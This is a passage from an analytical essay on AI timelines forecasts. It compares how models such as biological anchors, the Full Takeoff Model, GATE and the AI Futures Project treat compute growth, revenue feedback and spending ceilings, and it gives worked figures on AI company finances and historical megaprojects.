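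A much larger revision followed. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, a speed-up that large by November 2026 had less than a 4% chance.

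All the forecasters now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and the others had expected it later.

Compute assumptions explain little of this shift. On METR's figures, everything apart from AI's own contribution, including any unusual growth in compute, sped up progress by a factor of about 1.2. One new forecast keeps the existing model and input distributions but discards every simulation that does not show a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. The median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in the remaining simulations is February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of AI's research taste gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating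 companies' reports of how much AI increases their researchers' output gives mid-2028.

| Version | Compute growth | Treatment of a slowdown | Main forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Largest run grows 4- to 6-fold a year up to 2027 | Crude allowance before the superhuman coder; no compute growth during takeoff | Superhuman coder in August 2027, corrected to November 2029 |
| December 2025 | Slower than in April | Compute and staff growth both slow, adding about a year | Automated Coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2032 (Lifland) |
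| April 2026 | Same as December | Same as December | Automated Coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) or mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| August 2026 | Same as December | Same as December, assuming no deliberate slowdown | Slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | Existing model, filtered to match METR's estimate | Assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

### Compute growth compared with the other inputs

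In the project's analysis, three inputs matter most for the date of the Automated Coder, and compute growth is not one of them. The three are how much easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, how long a doubling takes now, and how long the time horizon must become.

Kokotajlo's results show how much the assumption about the difficulty of doublings matters. If each doubling of the time horizon stays equally hard and his other settings remain as they were in December 2025, the Automated Coder arrives in 2034, five years later than in his main forecast. If the time horizon also doubles every four months, as it had recently been doing, the date is 2030. The project's revised input paths, which allow for slower growth in both compute and staff, delay the date by about one year. The shape of the time-horizon curve, which is mostly a matter of theory, can therefore move the date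 about five times as far.

Compute still matters. The project tested a modest slowdown, and a collapse in chip supply would have a much larger effect. Compute also affects progress indirectly, through experiments. The AI Futures Project notes that software provides most of the progress towards AGI in most of its simulations, but much of that software progress needs experiment compute. One of the inputs that most affect the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence is how much research would slow down if a company had a tenth of the experiment compute.

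The November forecast leaves less time for a slowdown to take effect. If the Superhuman AI Researcher is eight to ten months away, slowing the pace by one-fifth delays it by only two or three months. A slowdown would delay dates in the 2030s by more, because its effect would have years to accumulate.

### Whether forecasters should leave out money

The best argument for entering compute directly is that chips train models and run experiments, and money matters only for the chips it buys. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also gives some direct evidence of a link between compute and coding ability. It finds that, within two families of models, the logarithm of time horizon is roughly linear in the logarithm of training compute.

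Leaving out money also avoids the hardest part of GATE, the price of expanding quickly. A forecaster who knows how many chips the factories can make doesn't need to know how much buyers will pay for them. Other people can also check a path stated in chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions to AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Their figure covers the whole industry rather than the leading company, but it shows no slowdown in the growth of new capacity by November 2026.

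A modeller who enters compute growth directly doesn't have to ask whether the leading company can afford it. The April 2025 forecast can be checked with a rough cost estimate. GPT-4's training run cost about $78 million, so 1,000 times as much computation would cost $78 billion at the same price. If FLOP per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed, the cost in 2027 falls to about $26 billion. That is 13 times what Cotra's path allows for that year but about a tenth of her ceiling, so the forecast passes this check up to 2027. If training compute then kept growing 4.4-fold a year, the cost of the largest run would reach the ceiling, 1% of US GDP, in about 2029. A modeller using Cotra's ceiling would have to slow growth then, while one who enters compute directly can start the slowdown in any year that seems reasonable.

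Titotal, a blogger and physicist, also makes a broader complaint that applies here, which is that a model should have a strong conceptual justification or a record of matching data before anyone makes decisions based on it. The AI Futures Project replies that AI forecasts can't meet the standards of physics, that the alternative to modelling is intuition alone, and that its forecasters never relied entirely on the model. This is a fair defence of modelling in general, but a weaker one of an input path that rests largely on judgement, since a model does not improve the judgement that goes into it.

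The fixed percentages for training, experiments and AI coders are another simplification. A company short of chips would move them to wherever they helped most, which would soften the effect of a slowdown. The modellers considered letting the company choose the best split but found it hard to define "best". For example, a company that wanted the most capable model possible by the end of the year would use all its compute for experiments and then, at some point, switch it all to training, which isn't how AI companies behave. Treating training compute as one number is also a problem. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the idea of a single quantity determining capability "seems increasingly fraught".

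Fixing compute growth in advance is a bigger problem once AI starts to transform the economy. Even if AI automates all research in the model, the company gets no extra chips, although investors would have good reason to pay for them and AI could help design and build them. Davidson's model and GATE include parts of this feedback, while the AI Futures Project's forecasters adjust for it by hand. The model gave a 43% probability that superintelligence would follow the Automated Coder within three years. In December 2025 Lifland raised this to 60% in his own forecast, largely because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. In August Halstead gave each of his simulations a maximum takeoff length, picked at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit.

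## How AI revenue feeds back into spending

None of the five models calculates spending from what AI companies earn. Some of them let AI's success affect spending in other ways.

| Link from AI's success to spending | How it works | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Spending or compute follows a path set in advance | Biological anchors, Direct Approach, AI Futures Project's models |
| Capability threshold | Spending growth changes once AI can do a certain share of tasks | Full Takeoff Model |
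| Growth of total output | AI enlarges the economy, which raises any budget or ceiling set as a share of output | Full Takeoff Model, GATE |
| Anticipation | Investors spend now because they expect gains later | GATE |
| Financing from sales | AI companies spend what they earn, plus what investors add | None of the five |

The Full Takeoff Model uses a capability threshold, called wake-up, in place of revenue. GATE has no companies and therefore no AI sales. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the AI Futures Project uses revenue figures only to help set the compute requirement. Faster revenue growth can therefore make the Automated Coder arrive sooner in its model without giving the company more chips.

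Growth in total output is a poor substitute for AI revenue when modelling spending on compute. Suppose AI adds $1 trillion a year to the world economy and AI companies collect a tenth of it. A spending ceiling of 1% of gross world product rises by $10 billion, but if the companies put half of their new revenue into compute, they have $50 billion more to spend. If they collected only a hundredth of the gains, they would have $5 billion more, and the ceiling would still rise by $10 billion.

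### A revenue-financed rule

A model could finance spending from sales with a rule like this:

*S = ρR + F*

S is yearly spending on computing power, R is yearly AI revenue, and ρ is the share of revenue left for computing power after salaries and other costs. F is outside capital, which includes money from new shares, loans, savings from earlier fundraising and, at a company like Google, profits from other businesses.

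Spending can outgrow revenue only while outside capital grows faster than both, which means investors pay a larger share of the bill every year. Suppose they will add at most m dollars for each dollar of reinvested revenue. Spending then can't exceed (1 + m)ρR. If planned spending grows by a factor of a each year and revenue by a factor of b, spending reaches that limit after:

*years = ln((1 + m)ρR₀ ÷ S₀) ÷ (ln a − ln b)*

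A hypothetical company has $40 billion in revenue and reinvests half of it in computing power. Its total spending on computing power is $30 billion, which it plans to double every year, while its revenue grows 1.5-fold a year. Investors will contribute at most $2 for each reinvested dollar. By the formula, planned spending reaches the limit of available funding after 2.4 years. All amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

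| Year | Planned spending | Reinvested revenue | Outside capital | Actual spending | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 30 | – |
| 1 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 100% |
| 2 | 120 | 45 | 75 | 120 | 100% |
| 3 | 240 | 68 | 135 | 203 | 69% |
| 4 | 480 | 101 | 203 | 304 | 50% |

From year 4 on, spending grows at the same rate as revenue. The timing is very sensitive to revenue growth. If revenue grew 1.8-fold a year instead of 1.5-fold, the company would take 6.6 years to reach the limit.

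A fixed limit on outside capital slows spending growth more. If investors provided no more than $100 billion a year, spending would grow by 40% in year 3 and only 20% in year 4, well below the growth rate of revenue. Spending growth would then climb back towards 50% as revenue came to fund most of the spending.

The largest data-centre builders are close to the limit of what they can fund from operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. Epoch AI finds that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has grown by about 70% a year since 2023, while their operating cash flow has grown by about 23%. If these trends continue, their combined spending would exceed their cash flow from around the third quarter of 2026. Oracle's spending already exceeds its cash flow, while Microsoft's would not do so until about the third quarter of 2028.

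After that point, the companies have to use savings, borrow or issue shares to keep raising their capital spending. If both trends continued, outside money would have to cover about 28% of capital spending one year after the crossing and 48% after two years. According to Reuters figures in The Next Web (2026), analysts expect the five companies' yearly capital spending to rise by about $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, but expect their cash flow to rise by only about $340 billion.

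### Extrapolating revenue to the size of the economy

The AI Futures Project also uses revenue for a simple forecast that involves no compute at all. In December 2025 it put the revenue of the leading AI companies at about $20 billion a year, growing 4.1-fold a year, and asked when this would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy:

*ln($100 trillion ÷ $20 billion) ÷ ln(4.1) ≈ 6 years*

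That gives a date around the end of 2031. The calculation assumes that growth stays constant while revenue rises 5,000-fold, and that companies can get the chips and money they need. The date depends far more on the growth rate than on the exact target. Aiming for $50 trillion brings it forward by only six months, but growth of threefold a year delays it to late 2033.

The forecasters give some weight to predicting AGI from revenue trends, but less than they give their model. Every earlier technology sector that grew this fast eventually levelled off, although they think AI could be an exception because in principle it can do everything. Revenue trends also change often, and nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI. The forecasters would rather predict the abilities that bring in the revenue.

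### Nesov's funding argument

Vladimir Nesov argues in his 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028* that funding can't sustain the current pace of scaling beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. He compares the roughly 24,000 chips OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 much faster chips planned for its 2026 data centre in Abilene, Texas. The data centre would have about 160 times as much computing power, which is growth of 3.55-fold a year over four years.

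Computing power per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year, so most of the growth in compute comes from larger budgets. Nesov estimates that the cost of building a frontier training system grew 2.35-fold a year, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026. At that pace, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considers borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030. He doubts anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had already crossed important capability thresholds. These figures cover the whole system, so they are much larger than the cost of a single training run.

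Once budgets stop growing, computing power grows only 1.4-fold a year. Nesov expects a 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 if the $140 billion systems get built. Repeating that increase at the slower rate would take another 22 years, until 2050.

One commenter on the essay counted chips instead of dollars and expected growth of 1.56-fold a year after the slowdown, partly because chip factories would keep expanding and chip designers' profit margins would shrink if demand weakened. Nesov replied that removing those margins entirely would shorten the 22 years by less than three. Another commenter thought that if compute growth slowed greatly by 2029, AI progress might not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use the computing power they already have.

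Nesov's pessimistic case, in which AI progress is slow for decades, requires more than a funding limit. It also supposes that reasoning training mostly draws out abilities a model already has, and that developers run out of natural text to train on.

### Company revenue in late 2026

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Quarterly growth fell from 144% to 47%, which would still multiply revenue 4.7-fold in a year if sustained.

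OpenAI is growing more slowly. Its quarterly revenue rose from $5.7 billion to $6.7 billion in the first half of the year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, and then by about 50% in the third quarter. But its annualised revenue at the end of November was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*.

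| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, first quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion | $5.7 billion |
| Revenue, second quarter | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | $80 billion (October) | $50 billion (November) |

The $80 billion is an estimate by the research firm Sacra, and the two companies may not calculate annualised revenue in the same way. But their total of $130 billion is well above the $82 billion that the AI Futures Project's extrapolation gives for the end of 2026. If revenue grew 4.1-fold a year from $130 billion, it would reach $100 trillion in mid-2031, a few months earlier than in the extrapolation. If growth slowed to twofold a year, it would reach that level in 2036.

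Anthropic can now pay for its computing power out of sales. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that the company's computing and infrastructure costs were $9.9 billion in the third quarter, or 58% of revenue. Those costs grew 4.8-fold in a year while revenue grew 12-fold, so a year earlier they were about one and a half times revenue.

OpenAI still depends on outside capital. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 figure. If fourth-quarter revenue matches the November rate, OpenAI will take in about $35 billion this year, far less than its computing bill. Forlini reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for just under three years at that rate.

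Suppose a training system costs its user 30% of the construction price each year, in line with GATE's depreciation rate. Suppose the company using it spends 58% of revenue on computing power, as Anthropic does, and half of that on its largest training system. Without outside capital, the company would need about $145 billion in annual revenue to afford Nesov's $140 billion system in 2028, and about $800 billion to afford his $770 billion system in 2030. Starting from Anthropic's third-quarter rate of $68 billion a year, revenue would have to grow about 1.5-fold a year to reach the first figure and 1.9-fold a year to reach the second.

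Anthropic's revenue has recently grown faster than either system would require. Even the slower increase in Sacra's estimates, from $65 billion in July to $80 billion in October, works out to 2.3-fold a year. The 2028 system therefore looks affordable. The 2030 system would require revenue to nearly double every year for about four years. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it does not expect growth to continue at comparable rates, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Price cuts and discounts already reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

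MarketWatch reports that Anthropic also has $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure commitments, of which $69.8 billion falls due by September 2027 and another $378 billion by the end of 2030. The $378 billion averages $116 billion a year. If computing stays at 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $200 billion in yearly revenue to pay that, three times the third-quarter rate.

*A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues* (Bernstein and Cummings, 2026) cites several estimates that companies across the wider industry need $2.4–3.0 trillion in added yearly AI revenue by 2030 to justify their investments. That is five to six times what they make now, so revenue would have to grow a little over 50% a year for four years. Bernstein and Cummings think AI is a bubble. But if the AI Futures Project's 4.1-fold growth continued, the leading AI companies alone would pass $3 trillion in yearly revenue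 in 2029.

Nesov was right that computing budgets can't grow indefinitely without sales, but his funding limit depends on sales growing too slowly to support those budgets, which has become less likely. Anthropic's sales have grown faster than its computing costs, although OpenAI's last two months look more like the case he had in mind. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, it would come before the funding limit takes effect.

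### Why the direction of the link matters

When companies invest in anticipation, they build data centres before AI can earn back the cost, so spending can run ahead of capability. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work backwards from capital spending to what companies must expect from AI. In the simplest version of their model, the chance of a jump in productivity multiplies the best amount of AI capital to hold today by:

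*(1 − p + p × e^((1 − α)ξ))^(1/(1 − α))*

Here p is the probability of a jump in the next period, e^ξ is the factor by which productivity would rise, and α is capital's share of output. They estimate that the capital spending forecast for 2027 makes sense only if productivity in the AI sector rises about 2.7-fold. If α is one-third, a 50% chance of another jump that size justifies holding 78% more capital now, so companies will have built the data centres even if the jump never comes. The method assumes that companies invest sensibly, so it would overstate AI's productivity if they were racing for market share or were too optimistic.

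When companies finance spending from sales, a shortfall in capability slows later progress. Suppose revenue rises by ε OOMs for each OOM of effective compute, with ε below 1, and spending stays proportional to revenue. The identity for effective compute then implies:

*g(effective compute) = (g(FLOP per dollar) + g(software efficiency)) ÷ (1 − ε)*

If FLOP per dollar grows by 0.10 OOMs a year, software efficiency grows by 0.15 and ε is 0.5 (all invented values), effective compute grows by 0.50 OOMs a year. If software growth slows to 0.10, effective compute growth falls to 0.40. This drop of 0.10 is twice the 0.05 drop on a fixed spending path, because weaker models bring in less money to train their successors. The feedback also doubles the benefit when software improves faster than expected.

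In practice, outside capital depends partly on sales, because investors use current revenue to judge future profits. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). That is more than it has committed to pay for computing by next September. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and is still struggling to raise the money.

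Investors may therefore pull back just when a company's revenue disappoints. Suppose that in the invented company's third year, investors added only $1 for each dollar the company reinvested, instead of $2. Spending would then grow by 12% rather than 69%, even with no change in revenue.

Long contracts delay this effect, since a company has to keep paying for computing power it has already ordered. But 吕 reports that about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's commitments depend on conditions such as its partners securing financing. If lenders became more cautious, some of that computing power could arrive late or cost more, even if Anthropic's own sales did not fall.

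## What the ceilings measure and what supports them

Cotra and Davidson both limit the largest training run to 1% of output, but Davidson's limit is almost four times as high, because he uses gross world product (GWP) and she uses US GDP. Davidson also caps the world's yearly spending on AI chips at 10% of GWP, but most of that spending would be for work other than the largest training run. The Direct Approach's median ceiling for a single run is 0.14% of GWP. GATE and the AI Futures Project's models set no such ceiling.

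### The ceilings in 2026 dollars

To compare these limits, each has to become the cost of a single training run in the same year.

The calculation starts with US GDP. Berg and Ho's *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (2025) puts 0.4% of US GDP at about $122 billion, which implies a total of roughly $31 trillion for 2026. World output is less certain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) equates $1 trillion of AI capital spending with 3% of US GDP and almost 1% of gross world product (GWP), which implies a US share of up to a third. The GWP figures in GATE and the Direct Approach imply a share of 25% to 28%.

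Estimating the cost of one run from total spending takes two more steps. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google owned about a quarter, but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, probably used less than half of Google's share.

The share of a developer's computing power that goes into its largest run is the hardest number to estimate. Cotra's estimate that a whole project costs 2 to 10 times as much as its final run implies a share of 10% to 50%. But a company also needs computing power to serve customers, which lowers the share. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. If its largest run cost between $500 million and $1 billion, that run accounted for only 3% to 6% of this spending.

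| Conversion factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| US share of world output | 25% | 27% | 33% |
| World output, with US GDP at $31 trillion | $94 trillion | $115 trillion | $124 trillion |
| Leading developer's share of world AI computing power | 10% | 12% | 15% |
| Share of that developer's computing power in its largest run | 3% | 10% | 50% |
| Largest run's share of world AI computing power | 0.3% | 1.2% | 7.5% |

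The next table applies these factors. The low end of each range combines all the low values and the high end combines all the high ones, so the ranges are wider than confidence intervals would be.

| Published figure | Total allowed a year | Cost of the largest run | Range for the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors: 1% of US GDP for one run | not limited | $310 billion | depends only on US GDP |
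| Direct Approach: 0.14% of GWP for one run (80% interval 0.0137% to 1.46%) | not limited | $160 billion | $13 billion to $1.8 trillion |
| Full Takeoff Model: 1% of GWP for one run | $11.5 trillion | $1.15 trillion | $0.94 to $1.24 trillion |
| Full Takeoff Model: 10% of GWP for all chips, divided as in 2025 | $11.5 trillion | $140 billion | $28 to $930 billion |
| GATE: optimum of 24% of GWP, divided as in 2025 | $28 trillion | $330 billion | $70 billion to $2.2 trillion |

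Cotra's sheet gives about $250 billion for 2026 because it uses 2020 dollars. The GATE row shows an optimum rather than a ceiling, and its total includes research. Dividing that total among developers also departs from *GATE*, which assumes a single planner.

The two Full Takeoff Model rows differ by a factor of eight. Davidson lets one run use a tenth of the world's computing power, while the largest run now uses perhaps 1.2%. To reach his limit of 1% of GWP on a run, the leading developer would need to have a much larger share of the world's chips or put many more of its chips into that run.

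A training run could reach Davidson's 10% within a few years. In an illustration by Epoch AI, two developers start with 20% of the world's computing power between them. If they quadruple their computing power every year while the world total triples, they have about 80% within five years. If each then held 40% and used a quarter of it for one run, that run would use 10% of the world total. A government could get part of the way sooner by pooling computing resources in a national project, which Berg and Ho estimate would give the largest project 4 to 5 times as much computing power.

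Cotra's 1% is a very high limit. If the largest run kept its present share of world computing power, a $310 billion run would imply total spending of $26 trillion a year, or 22% of GWP. If the run used Davidson's 10% share instead, total spending would be $3.1 trillion a year, about three times the current level.

These conversions assume that spending on new chips in a year equals the value that chips lose to wear that year. This is nearly right at a ceiling, where spending grows slowly, but badly wrong now. If the stock of chips grows 70% a year in value and loses 30% of its value to wear, purchases are more than three times the loss. The largest run of 2026 is therefore easier to estimate from a developer's computing bill than from world investment.

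### How close spending is to the ceilings

Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Much of that investment is in ordinary computing. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, attributes about 0.8% of GDP to AI and about 1.5% to all computing infrastructure. The share for all computing infrastructure averaged 0.7% from 2015 to 2022.

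Epoch AI isolates AI spending by extending the 2015–2022 trend in spending on computers and counting everything above it as AI, then adding data-centre construction and an estimate for networking equipment. This method gives too low a figure if companies have cut other computer purchases to pay for AI. It also leaves out data centres that American companies build abroad.

Company accounts give larger totals. Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle reported about $150 billion of capital spending in the first quarter, equivalent to 2% of US GDP, according to *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026). That total includes spending abroad and some that has little to do with AI.

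| Spending in 2026, at a yearly rate | Amount | Share of US GDP | Share of GWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure in the United States | $250 billion | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| All computing infrastructure in the United States | $430 billion | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Capital spending by five cloud companies | $600 billion | 2% | 0.5% |
| World capital spending on AI | nearly $1 trillion | 3% | 0.9% |
| OpenAI's whole computing budget | $50 billion | 0.16% | 0.04% |
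| One training run using a tenth of that budget | $5 billion | 0.016% | 0.004% |

The 1.4% covers every company's buildings and equipment, including machines that will run for years and machines that never train a model. Cotra's 1% limit covers only the computation in one training run, so the higher figure doesn't mean that her limit has been passed. If OpenAI put its entire 2026 computing budget into a single run, it would spend a sixth of what she allows. A run that took 10% of that budget, or $5 billion, would have to become about 60 times as expensive to reach her ceiling. The gap would be about 200-fold if the run took 3% of the budget and about 12-fold if it took 50%.

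World spending on compute, including buildings and power equipment, is just under 1% of GWP, so chip purchases alone are less than a tenth of Davidson's limit of 10% of GWP.

Financing could become a problem long before one run costs 1% of US GDP. Hadshar reports that the tournament's forecasters generally thought it unwise to run experiments for more than a few months, which may limit the cost of a single run. If chips and data centres lose 30% of their value each year, a four-month run costs a tenth of what the system cost to build. A run at Cotra's limit of $310 billion would then need a $3.1 trillion system. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov doubts that even a $770 billion system would be funded, and a four-month run on that system would cost only $77 billion, a quarter of Cotra's limit.

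### The Manhattan Project and Apollo

Cotra based her ceiling of 1% of US GDP on the Manhattan and Apollo projects, but annual spending on each peaked at 0.4%, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. That share would be about $124 billion in 2026. Berg and Ho use 0.8% for Apollo, but that figure covers all of NASA, and the Congressional Research Service's budget figures suggest NASA's share was about 0.6%.

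The total cost of each project supports a higher figure. Casey Dreier of The Planetary Society calculates that the whole lunar effort, scaled to the size of the 2020 economy, would have cost $717 billion. That is 3.4% of one year's GDP, spread over more than a decade. The Manhattan Project lasted five fiscal years and took at most 0.4% of GDP in each, so its total was at most 2% of one year's GDP.

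A ceiling of 1% of GDP for one training run is therefore above the peak-year figures and below the totals. But Cotra took the ceiling from the cost of whole projects and applied it to the final run alone. By her ratio, a project whose final run cost 1% of GDP would cost 2% to 10% of GDP in total. That total would match the lunar effort's only if the final run accounted for about 30% of it, and the Manhattan Project's only if the run accounted for at least half.

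A training run can cost much less than the programme that pays for it. Berg and Ho imagine a national project in which the United States spends $244 billion a year for three years, then trains one model for 100 days on all the hardware. The run reaches 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, nearly 6,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. If the equipment lasts four years, the run uses up about $50 billion of its value, or 0.16% of GDP. A programme on the scale of NASA in the 1960s would therefore fund a run costing one-sixth of Cotra's ceiling.

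The 0.4% is what it cost to build the bomb, and there is also little reason to think it was the most the government would have paid. The Manhattan Project took 1% of federal spending in its peak year, which implies that the government was spending roughly 40% of national output. In early 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check". The project cost $2.2 billion, about 15 times the original estimate of $148 million, though that estimate covered two fewer years.

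But urgency alone doesn't produce large budgets. President Carter called the energy crisis the greatest challenge the country would face, except for preventing war, yet federal research on energy technology peaked at only 0.1% of GDP. The Congressional Research Service points out that energy research had several conflicting goals and depended on private customers, while the government itself wanted the bomb and the Moon landing. AI companies also depend mainly on private customers, so unless a government takes over, their spending will depend more on expected profits than on national determination.

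### Railways and telecoms

Infrastructure booms are a closer match for how companies pay for AI, because private investors financed much of them in the hope of profit. The research firm TS Lombard expects the United States to invest about 2% of GDP in AI and data centres in 2026 (Roeloffs, 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*). The firm thinks the build-out is on course to surpass the late-nineteenth-century railway boom as the largest infrastructure project in American history.

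If TS Lombard is right, no American infrastructure boom has been large enough to support Davidson's limit of 10% of GWP for chips alone. His figure depends on AI replacing a large part of human labour, which railways did not do. Individual projects are a better comparison for the limits on a single training run. The largest of the dot-com era, at the telecoms companies Global Crossing and Level 3, cost $10 billion to $14 billion around 2000, or a little over 0.1% of US GDP. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 is a larger share of GDP, though it pays for more than one project.

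A stock of AI chips is also harder to sustain at a given share of GDP than a stock of railways, because chips wear out sooner. If chips depreciate by 30% a year, a country with chips worth 5% of its GDP would have to spend 1.5% of GDP a year just to replace them. Railways of the same value would need only 0.15% if track and stations lost 3% of their value a year. A past boom in long-lived assets is therefore weak evidence of how long investors will keep paying for AI chips.

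### CSET's forecast of an unaffordable trend

In *AI and Compute*, a report for CSET, Lohn and Musser (2022) tried to estimate when the largest training runs would become too expensive. They extended OpenAI's trend, in which training compute doubled every 3.4 months. At Google's advertised prices, a run on this trend would cost more than $450 million by the end of 2021, about $13 billion (as much as the search for the Higgs boson) by May 2023, and more than US GDP by June 2026.

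Cheaper computation would barely delay the date when the cost passes GDP. The delay would be five months if FLOP per dollar doubled every four years, and 11 months if it doubled every two years. Lohn and Musser also expected a shortage of chips. If the trend continued, by December 2025 a single model would need every graphics processor in every data centre for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two to three years at the latest, and might already have broken.

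One of their benchmarks puts Apollo's yearly cost at 2.2% of GDP, or about $450 billion, but 2.2% was its share of federal spending. The correct figure is 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $80 billion. The error makes little difference to the argument, because costs on the trend grow so fast that they reach $80 billion only about eight months before they reach $450 billion.

The trend did break, well before cost approached any of these benchmarks. Berg and Ho estimate that training Grok 3, a 2025 model from the AI company xAI, took about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On the old trend, a run of that size would have happened around August 2022, about two and a half years earlier. The largest run in 2025 probably used around 1% of the world's AI computing power.

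Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what came next. They expected progress to rely more on better algorithms and specialised applications than on scaling up computation. Developers instead kept scaling, more slowly but still rapidly, and Grok 3 used about 19 times as much computation as GPT-4. CSET's later study *Scaling AI* found signs that demand for the largest models was slowing, but by May 2026 Epoch AI was describing explosive growth in demand for them.

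The Washington think tank CNAS (2024) was more optimistic about what developers could afford. It estimated that, without government help, private companies the size of today's large technology firms could pay for about a million times GPT-4's effective compute, counting algorithmic progress.

CSET's argument convincingly rules out a growth rate but gives almost no support to any particular ceiling. Growth had already fallen behind the old trend when GPT-4 was trained at a cost of about $78 million. 1% of US GDP was more than 3,000 times as much, so something other than the size of the economy had slowed the growth of training runs.

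Construction time is one likely cause of further slowdowns. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a company can obtain up to $1 billion of chips in about half a year, but a very large data centre or power plant costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years. These delays can hold back spending while it is still a small fraction of any ceiling.

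### Whether a fixed share of output makes sense

Cotra's and Davidson's percentages describe different situations, so a single fixed share can't cover both. Cotra's is a guess at what people would pay to attempt something extraordinary, and Davidson's is a guess at what they would pay once AI was doing much of the world's work.

A more useful limit would depend on what a model could earn. Suppose a run costs $1.15 trillion, Davidson's limit for 2026, and the resulting model stays competitive for two years. To break even, the developer would have to earn about $575 billion a year above running costs. That is about 0.5% of world output, and more than four times the combined annualised revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026. Investors might accept the risk if an earlier model had earned a large part of that sum. Without such a model, a cost of only 1% of GWP would not be a reason to fund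 the run.

AI could also raise the ceiling by enlarging the economy. If US GDP grew 3% a year, Cotra's limit would rise from $310 billion to about $420 billion in ten years. At 20% growth, it would reach $1.9 trillion, about six times its starting level. But the faster growth starts only after AI has begun to transform the economy, and until then the ceiling constrains spending about as much as it would in an ordinary economy.

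Output may also grow much less than AI's abilities. According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, even an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises GDP only about fourfold in Davidson's growth model if physical capital and technology stay the same. A ceiling set as a share of output would then rise by at most 0.6 orders of magnitude until new factories and better technology raised output further.

A ceiling set as a share of world output is especially generous if one country does most of the investing. TS Lombard expects more than 80% of AI investment in 2026 to be in the United States, which produces only about 27% of world output. If that pattern continued, reaching Davidson's limit of 10% of GWP would require spending on AI chips in the United States to equal about 30% of US GDP. Much of the money would have to come from abroad, or other countries would have to build far more data centres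 than they do now.

A ceiling in dollars also doesn't determine how much computation the money buys. The price of an hour of chip time rose about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. The Federal Reserve (2026) identifies high-bandwidth memory as a growing constraint, and two companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. If buyers bid up the price of scarce memory, AI spending can rise towards its ceiling while computation grows much more slowly.

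## How much the forecast dates depend on spending growth and ceilings

When a model fixes its spending path in advance, five numbers determine the forecast date. The first two are in orders of magnitude (OOMs) and the other three are in OOMs per year.

- *G* is the gap in effective compute between today's largest training run and the compute requirement.
- *h* is the room below the ceiling, or how far spending could rise today before reaching it.
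- *s* is the growth rate of spending until it reaches the ceiling.
- *q* is the combined growth rate of FLOP per dollar and software efficiency.
- *y* is the growth rate of economic output, which raises the ceiling.

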